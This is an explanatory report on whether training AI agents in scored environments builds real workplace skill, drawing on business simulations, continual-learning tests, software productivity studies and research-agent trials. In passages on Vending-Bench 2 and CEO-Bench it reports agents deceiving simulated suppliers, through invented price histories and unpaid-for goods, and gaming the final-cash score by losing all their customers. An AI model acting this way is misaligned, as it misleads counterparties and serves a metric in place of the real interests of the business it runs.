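Suppose agents take over 80% of the accountant's hours at no cost, and the remaining 20% stays as it is. Each unit of output still needs a fifth of the time it used to, so her output can rise at most fivefold:

maximum output = 1 / (1 − share of hours taken over) = 1 / 0.2 = 5

The same formula allows a tenfold rise at 90% and a twentyfold rise at 95%, so automating the last few hours raises output far more than automating the first few. Checking the agents' work lowers the limit. If checking takes a fifth as long as the work used to, the accountant spends 16% of her old hours on it in addition to the remaining 20%, and her output can rise only about 2.8 times.

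The limit does not hold if the remaining work stops growing in step with output. Once the two department heads agree on how to divide the rent, for instance, the accountant can use that division in any number of reports. Even if the limit does hold, a fivefold rise would transform the profession. But if agents can do only the work that someone assigns to them, making them better at that work will not raise the limit. The work in the table's last column would then determine how many accountants a firm needs.

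### Running a simulated business

In three benchmarks, an agent runs a business for a simulated year or more, which tests some of what the accountant's tasks leave out. The agent decides what to do each day, and its earlier decisions affect its later choices. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a company that sells software subscriptions. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a Chinese online marketplace where the agent can run up to four shops. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a vending machine. That benchmark is from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in real and simulated businesses.

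| | CEO-Bench | E-Commerce Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 500 days | 365 days | One year |
| Starting money | $1 million | ¥100,000 | $500 |
| Runs | 3 for each of 16 models | 5 for each of 18 models | 5 or 6 for each model |
| Best result | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million (best run) | GPT-5.6 Sol, ¥1.43 million (average) | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 (average) |
| Comparison | Fixed rules, $15.8 million | None | Strong human strategy, about $63,000 (estimate) |

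CEO-Bench mainly tests acting on incomplete information and waiting for results. The agent cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support records and social media. Research spending takes days or weeks to improve the product. Customers' preferences and competitors keep changing.

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the starting $1 million. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

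A simple program beat every model by keeping prices fixed, concentrating on a few groups of customers and adjusting capacity to recent use. The comparison favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulation and reported the best one, while an agent had to learn how the market worked as it ran the company. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished above its starting balance, so long-term planning was not the only difficulty. However, a new company may also need more than 50 days to recover its costs.

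GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make on the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The human figure is an estimate, not the result of a person's attempt. Models also rank differently here than on assigned professional tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads both the healthcare and finance parts of DayJob, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports its average as $9,235, behind GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol ($14,428), Claude Opus 5 ($11,182) and Grok 4.7 ($10,537). Skill at assigned tasks therefore seems a poor guide to how well an agent will run even a very small business.

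Even a year-long simulation ends, and its score can leave out what happens afterwards. In their best CEO-Bench runs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost all their customers before the simulation ended but kept the cash they had made. This was a reasonable strategy because the score is the cash held at the end, but a real owner would be left with a company with no customers. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The final bank balance reflects the harm to a firm's reputation only if the simulated suppliers react as real ones would.

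### Do the agents learn during the year?

Fan and colleagues tested directly whether an agent learns from the prices it has already paid. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent negotiates with suppliers and often buys the same item from the same honest supplier several times. The researchers compared the price of each repeat order with the lowest price the agent had paid before. They then shuffled the agent's prices into a random order to see how much it would overpay by chance.

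Of the 18 models, 16 did no better than chance, and 15 of those did clearly worse. For 17 models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money but sent 18.5% of its order spending to fraudulent suppliers. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the Alibaba team that led the study, learned best. Fixed rules determine the suppliers' prices, which limits the room for favouritism, but the team also chose how to measure learning. The measure is also narrow, because an agent could learn a lot about selling without getting better at haggling.

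The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 series of five assignments, which span 89 roles. In one series, an engineer on a chip team compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, tests their security and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments draw on earlier files, methods and preferences, and the agent must meet every criterion in an assignment's rubric to reach the next one. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness can keep notes and reusable procedures, even from one series to the next.

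The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the assignments when it had one try at each. It passed 47.7% when it could see which part of the rubric it had failed and try again, and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 series. Across the 17 systems tested, the second try added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

Opus 5's pass rate did not keep falling over a series, although later assignments have more criteria. With two tries, it passed the first assignment in 103 series, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. These counts make the later assignments look harder for Opus 5 than they were, because it reached each one only after passing the one before. Of the assignments it reached at each stage, it passed 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. Experience may have helped, or the series that Opus 5 got through may have been easier. The *Continual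 Learning Exam* notes that measuring what agents carry over between series would require a comparison in which the harness's memory is wiped before each series.

Some of the failures may also be errors by the language model that judges the work. It matched human judgments on 96.9% of individual criteria, but even a small error rate can matter because one failed criterion fails the whole assignment. An average assignment has about 27 criteria, so if the judge's errors were independent and equally likely on every criterion, a flawless submission would pass only about 42% of the time. The errors must follow some other pattern, since Opus 5 passed 79% of first assignments with one try.

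### The argument about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that this kind of learning most separates current models from full workers. He wrote that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. A language model's weights do not change while it works, so it loses what it picked up in a session when the session ends. Its user can only write better instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written instructions for the next student, who has to play from them.

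Patel also considered reinforcement learning, and pointed out that his video editors had become very good without anyone building an environment for each small part of their work. He did not think models would always be unable to learn this way, and expected them to become far more valuable once they could, partly because many copies could share what each had learned.

A long enough context could let a model keep the whole record of a job and learn from it, but that record soon becomes very long. In E-Commerce Bench, the harness removes the oldest text as the record approaches 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.5 lost 3.6 million tokens, about 28 times that amount. Having room for the text may not be enough either. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested earlier models on the original vending machine, and every model had runs in which it broke down, for example by forgetting orders. These breakdowns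 had no clear connection with when the context filled up.

Written memory takes up less space because the agent keeps only what it expects to need. In CEO-Bench, the harness clears the agent's history every simulated week and leaves only a memory file the agent can edit. Claude Fable 5 still turned $1 million into $12.6 million in its best run, so notes can sustain a strategy for 500 days. But an agent has to decide to write notes and then use them. In E-Commerce Bench, only 2.1% of tool calls were to the memory store. An AI shop manager in San Francisco wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

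Playing the saxophone, Patel's example, is a skill that people cannot pass on through written instructions. Much of what the accountant learns is easier to write down, such as which supplier bills late and whose forecasts are too high. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for a video editor's sense of timing than for much office work. However, the accountant's judgement of which odd figures deserve attention may also be hard to put into words.

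Developers could also change a model's weights by training it on records of real work. But GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and the work of a real September is done only once. A developer could rebuild that month as a scored environment, but Patel's editors never needed one built for them. Employers may also refuse to let a shared model learn from confidential accounts, and a separate model for each employer would cost more.

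Training a neural network on one task after another can also overwrite what it learned first, as researchers have known since 1989. Xi and colleagues trained small models in five environments in turn, and the models lost little of what they had learned earlier, but years of changing work would be a much harder test.

The last reply is to build environments that reward learning itself. Suppose an agent does ten assignments at a simulated firm, and only its results on the last five count towards the reward. Training would then favour early behaviour that helped later, such as taking good notes or asking why a figure looked odd. The agent would already have learned how to learn on the job, so its weights could stay fixed there. The *Continual Learning Exam* suggests using its assignments for training, but reports results only for models with fixed weights.

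Such training would be expensive. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 at public prices, so a group of 16 attempts would cost more than $4,000, though a developer would probably pay less to run its own model. It would also be very hard to tell from a single score for 500 days which decisions mattered. This reply answers Patel only if the habit of learning carries over to workplaces unlike the simulated ones, which is another form of far transfer.

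### What developers could score

Finding a problem is one of the easier features to add to the accountant's tasks. The designer can hide a problem in the files, as DayJob does with its misread share price, and penalise false alarms so that the agent does not learn to report everything. But the designer has to think of the problem first. It is harder to score whether an agent chose the most valuable of hundreds of possible problems. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* uses the market to judge that choice by having AI systems invent businesses and compete for real profit. Eight of these businesses had each made at most four sales and lost between $18 and $503, though many new businesses lose money at first.

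A scored environment can also include responsibility for work after delivery. It can continue after the agent submits the accounts and later present an auditor's question or a corrected invoice. Longer attempts take more compute, and the simulation has to end at some point, so the agent may still neglect whatever happens after that.

Old records can supply some of the delayed consequences of an agent's decisions. A developer could give the agent a firm's accounts for 2023 and compare the warranty provision it sets with the claims that arrived by 2025. This works because the size of the provision does not affect how many products break. It does not work for a decision such as raising prices, because the records contain only the results of the prices the firm charged. For those decisions the developer needs a simulator, and the agent learns the simulator designer's theory of how customers behave.

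Training environments can't teach an agent in advance what is known only inside a particular firm. A developer can give an important fact only to a simulated colleague, so that the agent has to think of asking. Learning to ask would be useful at any firm, but the agent would still have to learn each new firm's facts on the job.

Settling unclear aims is much harder to score. A developer can simulate the heads of sales and production and reward the agent for getting them to agree, but they may agree on a bad division of the rent, and there is no correct one to compare it with. A rubric could require the agent to ask each head what they will use the figures for, but it would be hard to test whether both would still consider the agreement fair a year later. A language model playing a department head may also give way sooner than a person whose bonus depends on the result.

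Part of the accountant's responsibility is answering for mistakes, which is not a skill. When the auditor finds the wrong entry from March, the firm needs someone who can explain it and who may lose a job or a professional licence over it. Training could make an agent less likely to enter the wrong figure, but the firm and the law would still have to determine who answers for the accounts.

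## What has happened when agents were given real work?

Employers have already given agents a lot of real work, most of it in software. Training environments are also most plentiful there (coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's training run), so if practice in scored environments builds workplace competence, software should be among the first fields where it appears. The apparent size of the gains depends on what researchers count, because an agent can multiply the amount of code a team writes without the team finishing more products or gaining more users.

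### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, credits an agent if its patch (a proposed code change) passes a set of tests. In a real project, the patch would also have to satisfy a maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the software. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a study in which four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 patches by people that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

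The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections must reflect personal taste or changed standards. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human rate. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rates. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

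Some of those patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A grader that only runs the tests cannot reward an agent for following those conventions.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the first review. The study shows how far a test score can overstate the quality of a first draft, but METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

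A maintainer's approval is good evidence only if someone looked at the code. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. (A pull request is a patch that a developer has submitted for inclusion in the software.)

### Does AI save developers time?

METR has also run trials in which experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first, 16 developers attempted 246 tasks in early 2025. The tasks took longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save time. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks.

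| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One admitted to leaving out problems that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

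METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot study that avoids the problem of developers choosing their tasks by giving every participant the same one, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants had up to eight hours of their own working time and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

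Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the result measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not the total benefit of AI. The task is also unusually similar to a training task, because a program can time the script and compute a score.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

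Other things changed at the company during those months, so AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

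Developers do not seem to have exploited the pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, the way an agent exploits a weak grader. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers, who each had to handle twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but some faults take longer to appear and some never lead anyone to undo a change.

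AI also helped much less with old code. Adopting it raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap would also make sense if old software depends more on knowledge that exists only inside the firm, as much of the accountant's work does.

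### More code, but few extra releases

Completed pull requests are only a step towards software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happened at later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended.

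| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues also examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

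Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that each step still requires, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, each step's output depends on the previous step's output and on human effort. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between the two at 0.25. An elasticity of 0 would mean that more code could not make up for a shortage of reviewers, while a high value would mean that it easily could.

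A simple version of such a model, in which both inputs matter equally at the start, illustrates how strong this limit is:

output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

Here A is the output of the previous step and H is human effort, each relative to its level before AI. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. If A became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. Under these assumptions, agents that write more code would add almost nothing further to output unless they also took over some of the reviewing and releasing.

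Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopt it may differ from those who do not, although the matching reduces this problem. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

### Can agents do research?

Research by AI companies is a useful comparison because much of it is programming, but it also requires deciding what to investigate and whether the evidence is good enough, which is hard to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike the data it was designed for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model usage, and graphics processors for experiments. The researchers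 who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed problems with their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas like the authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

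The agents could also request reviews from a separate AI reviewer, which recommended rejection every time. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automated judge of research could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. They cannot tell whether this reviewer was reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have made the same recommendations.

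Two papers are a small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures occurred.

Researchers at OpenAI usually give agents smaller pieces of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, but the success rate alone does not measure what agents can do without help.

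OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that from March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They are also still unreliable at building the environments used to train and test later models. They succeeded at 29% of those tasks, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the follow-up.

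The rise in these rates may not come entirely from better models. The same report includes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success would rise even with the same model if they learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, but the figures would understate the improvement if they gave better models harder work.

METR spent 11 weeks examining work at Anthropic, where employees using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But the company's models had improved on benchmarks only about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them in informal polls with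 little effort, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

Even the figure of 1.9 may overstate the real improvement, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders also have to rely unusually heavily on METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors.

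### Less evidence from other occupations

Researchers have studied AI in customer support, law, consulting and writing. Demirer and colleagues cite a review in which most estimates of the productivity gain fall between 15% and 50%. Most of those estimates concern early tools, mainly chatbots and autocomplete, and people using them still decided what to ask and what to do with each answer. Less experienced workers gained the most in customer support and writing, as He and colleagues note in their summary of earlier work. These findings are useful evidence about AI as an assistant, but they do not show whether an agent trained in an environment like Corecraft could run a support desk.

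Epoch AI tested agents more directly by giving six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. As an employer, Epoch is well placed to judge whether such work is good enough to use, but one research organisation's tasks are a poor guide to performance in finance or administration.

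Many professionals have not yet tried agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists, conducted in February and March 2026, in which 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. Anthropic sells such an agent, and the survey measured adoption, not whether the research improved. The low figure is not evidence that agents do this work badly, because most respondents had not adopted them.

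### Causes of delay other than ability

An agent that can do a task in a test may be unable to do it at a firm because it lacks access. To match invoices with payments, it needs an account in the accounting system and permission to read bank records. The firm may reasonably refuse to give a new agent both, or may keep some of the records on paper. A scored environment comes with working tools and the right permissions, but at a firm someone has to connect the agent to each system and maintain the connections.

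People also need time to change how they work. The software company that He and colleagues studied had nearly ideal conditions, since it paid for the tools, didn't limit their use, and wanted its engineers to experiment. It still took ten months to reach its target. The estimated effect for individual developers was 1.51-fold three months after they started using AI and 1.99-fold after nine. Spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which a less enthusiastic company might not accept.

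Checking an agent's work can limit the time it saves, even when the agent makes few mistakes. Suppose a lawyer takes two hours to summarise a contract and half an hour to check an agent's summary, and has to write a new one whenever the agent's is wrong. If the agent is right half the time, each summary takes the lawyer an average of 90 minutes. If it is right 90% of the time, the average falls to 42 minutes, but raising accuracy to 99% saves only about 11 minutes more. The lawyer can avoid the half-hour of checking only by sending some summaries to clients unread.

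Whether the firm lets its lawyers skip a full check depends largely on who is liable for mistakes. If an unchecked summary leaves out a penalty clause, the client will hold the firm responsible, whatever the agent's average accuracy. The firm may therefore insist on a full check long after the agent has become more accurate than a junior lawyer, so the agent may save less time than its test scores suggest.

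### Why field studies can't isolate the training

Field studies measure whether tools are useful at work, but they can't show how much of that usefulness comes from training in scored environments. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from the effect of growing use by looking for a jump in output after each of three new Claude models was released. As a check, they tested August 2025, before any of the three was released, and found an equally large jump. The company's records didn't show which model each developer used, and people were learning to use the tools while the models improved.

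METR's pilot study avoids that confusion because it randomly assigned the model each person used. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, like the finished models compared on benchmarks, may differ in much more than their reinforcement learning. A larger trial would measure the difference between the two models more precisely, but it would not show what caused it.

Disappointing results are just as hard to trace to the training. When commits nearly triple but releases rise by only 30%, agents may lack the skill to review code and prepare releases, or companies may be unwilling to let them do this work. More training environments might teach agents the skill, but they would do little to make companies more willing to use it.

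The differences between tasks at OpenAI also don't settle how much practice matters. Programming has more training environments than any other kind of work, yet agents did far worse at writing code to run finished models than at monitoring training runs. But the programming tasks may have been harder, so practice could still have helped with both, and outsiders don't know what the agents had practised.

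## Could enough environments make broad generalisation unnecessary?

If agents improve mainly at work close to what they have practised, developers could have them practise nearly everything. Some supporters of this plan expect a large enough range of environments to produce general ability, as a large enough range of text did for language models. Others think it would make financial sense to teach a model white-collar work one task at a time, even if learning one task didn't help it with any other.

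### General ability from scale

The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds environments, hold the first view. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare reinforcement learning with language modelling before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a separate model for each job. GPT-3 could do many jobs from a few examples in its prompt, often better than the specialised models. Barnett and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning currently produces abilities that generalise poorly, but attribute this to the small number of environments.

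Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice a model would need. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining a frontier model would take about 1,000 times what DeepSeek used. With the same number of attempts per problem, that comes to about 6,000 years of tasks, so they put the order of magnitude at roughly 10,000 years.

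Nobody could write that much by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*. The agent receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, which is used to check the agent's work. The first tasks would be small command-line tools, and later ones would include websites, professional software and games. They concede that thorough tests are hard to write and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of anything. They also doubt that replication training would automate all labour, because a model could become an excellent programmer and still be poor at management or planning outside software.

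That doubt weakens the comparison with GPT-3, which learned from text about nearly every subject. Ten thousand years of copying software would be an enormous amount of practice at one kind of work. It would probably improve performance at some other kinds of work, though far from all of them, since practice on CodeGym's artificial puzzles improved a model's performance in retail customer service.

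### One task at a time

Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken gave the second reason in May 2025, in Patel's interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Douglas said that even if algorithmic progress stopped, current algorithms could automate white-collar work given enough of the right kinds of data. Bricken thought the automation would be worthwhile "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model", because the salaries are so large. Douglas considered a "drop-in white collar worker" very likely within two years and close to certain within five.

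Patel asked whether developers would have to spend a decade working through every small skill. Douglas said a developer can either pay people to break a skill into steps and give detailed feedback, or pay for computation and let the model keep trying until it succeeds. Bricken added that people need to be shown things too, and that someone who had never used Photoshop would probably look for a video of someone else using it.

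Their argument depends heavily on the phrase "the right kinds of data". Douglas himself said agents do well with a good feedback loop and struggle without one. He hoped longer goals would help, since it is easy to see whether a website works or a business makes money, but a model must first be able to get that far. He also acknowledged that a goal as broad as making money online leaves a lot of room for misbehaviour. Agents running a simulated vending business have since deceived suppliers, which gives that worry some support.

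Environment sellers make even broader claims. *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune's $43M Series A* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Deeptune's chief executive, Tim Lupo, believes AI can learn anything a developer can distil into an environment, from editing a video to modelling a company buyout in Excel. His claim leaves open how much of a job a developer can distil.

Several people in this debate have a financial interest in it. Mechanize's launch statement, reproduced in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, lists Douglas and Patel among its investors. Douglas's investment fits his argument, but Patel has become one of the best-known critics of the idea behind Mechanize's business.

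### Does the demand for environments suggest weak generalisation?

People learn the programs they need on the job, without rehearsing every one beforehand. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that if models will soon learn this way too, there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. He took AI companies' spending on environments as a sign that they expect models to keep generalising poorly.

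The spending has other possible explanations. A company can sell a spreadsheet skill now, whatever it expects models to do in three years. Practice in varied environments might also be how a model becomes good at learning, in which case the companies are working towards the ability Patel finds missing. Patel considered another reply, that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people who make this argument underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

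Patel gave the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her at a dinner that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objected that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that it would not be worth building a separate training system for each small task like this. A person can learn each one from a colleague's explanation.

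Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, went further in November 2025, saying in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to Ojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he compared models to a student who has memorised every trick for programming contests but lacks the flexibility of a more gifted classmate. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he also predicted another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what models can do.

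One of his examples was a model that does well on advanced coding tests but introduces a second bug while fixing the first. In Surge AI's office experiment, the trained model became better at keeping to the main requirement while fixing a smaller problem, which suggests that practice can reduce this kind of mistake. Such mistakes are therefore weaker evidence of a permanent limit, though the result does not show that the model generalises as well as a person.

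Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubted the learning signal. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he compared reinforcement learning to sucking supervision through a straw, because a long attempt ends in a single score. He was more positive two months later in his review of the year. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that training on verifiable rewards across many environments had led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning. The two statements are compatible, because a model can still learn useful behaviour from a poor signal if a developer runs enough attempts.

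Chetan Rane of Scale AI is closer to the middle. In February 2026 he saw both some generalisation and fundamental limits. According to Kantrowitz, limited generalisation means that people who build environments to teach a model to use banking websites have to prepare for almost every conceivable step a user might take.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, would rather skip a separate practice stage. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that agents should learn from a continuing stream of their own experience, with rewards based on effects in the world instead of human judgements. A health agent, for example, could learn over many months from its user's heart rate and sleep.

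Mechanize and Sutskever agree that models currently generalise poorly, but they disagree about the cause. If models have practised in too few environments, adding more should make each new kind of work easier to learn. If the problem is how models learn, each new environment will mostly improve the skill it trains, and developers will have to pay for every skill separately.

### What full coverage might cost

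As a rough illustration with invented figures, covering 900 occupations with 500 tasks each would take 450,000 tasks, which would cost $450 million at $1,000 per task.

The larger cost is computation. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the calculation behind Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task. It assumes that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. For 450,000 tasks, that is about $1.1 billion.

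Several of these figures are uncertain. The $15 is what customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, so a developer's own costs may be lower. Attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and Erdil and colleagues expected the average to grow fivefold in a year. The table shows how the bill changes with different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Tasks | Cost of tasks | Cost of computation | Total |
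|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt | 450,000 | $0.45 billion | $1.08 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $200 per task, 100,000 tokens per attempt | 450,000 | $0.09 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $20,000 per task, 5 million tokens per attempt | 450,000 | $9 billion | $10.8 billion | $19.8 billion |
| As in the first row, but with separate tasks for 1,000 employers in each occupation | 450 million | $450 billion | $1,080 billion | $1,530 billion |

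A large developer could afford the first bill. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026, about as much as the third bill. No developer could afford the fourth, so it matters a lot whether an agent that has learned accounting in general can pick up a particular firm's practices without more training.

Five hundred tasks per occupation may also be far too few. Surge's two models trained on 363 office tasks and 1,000 Corecraft tasks, and both still failed more than 60% of similar held-out tasks. At that rate, an agent would fail most of the work in every occupation on the list unless practice in one occupation also helped with others, and a developer counting on that would again be relying on transfer.

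Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) puts the requirement much higher, at hundreds of experts or more writing examples and rubrics for each skill. But Patel now accepts that this can be worth paying for. Training a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would make no sense, but a model can spread that cost over billions of sessions. He therefore thinks coverage can work for the common tasks of a software engineer or an accountant. He considers it an open question how much of each job consists of uncommon tasks.

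### What the money does not buy

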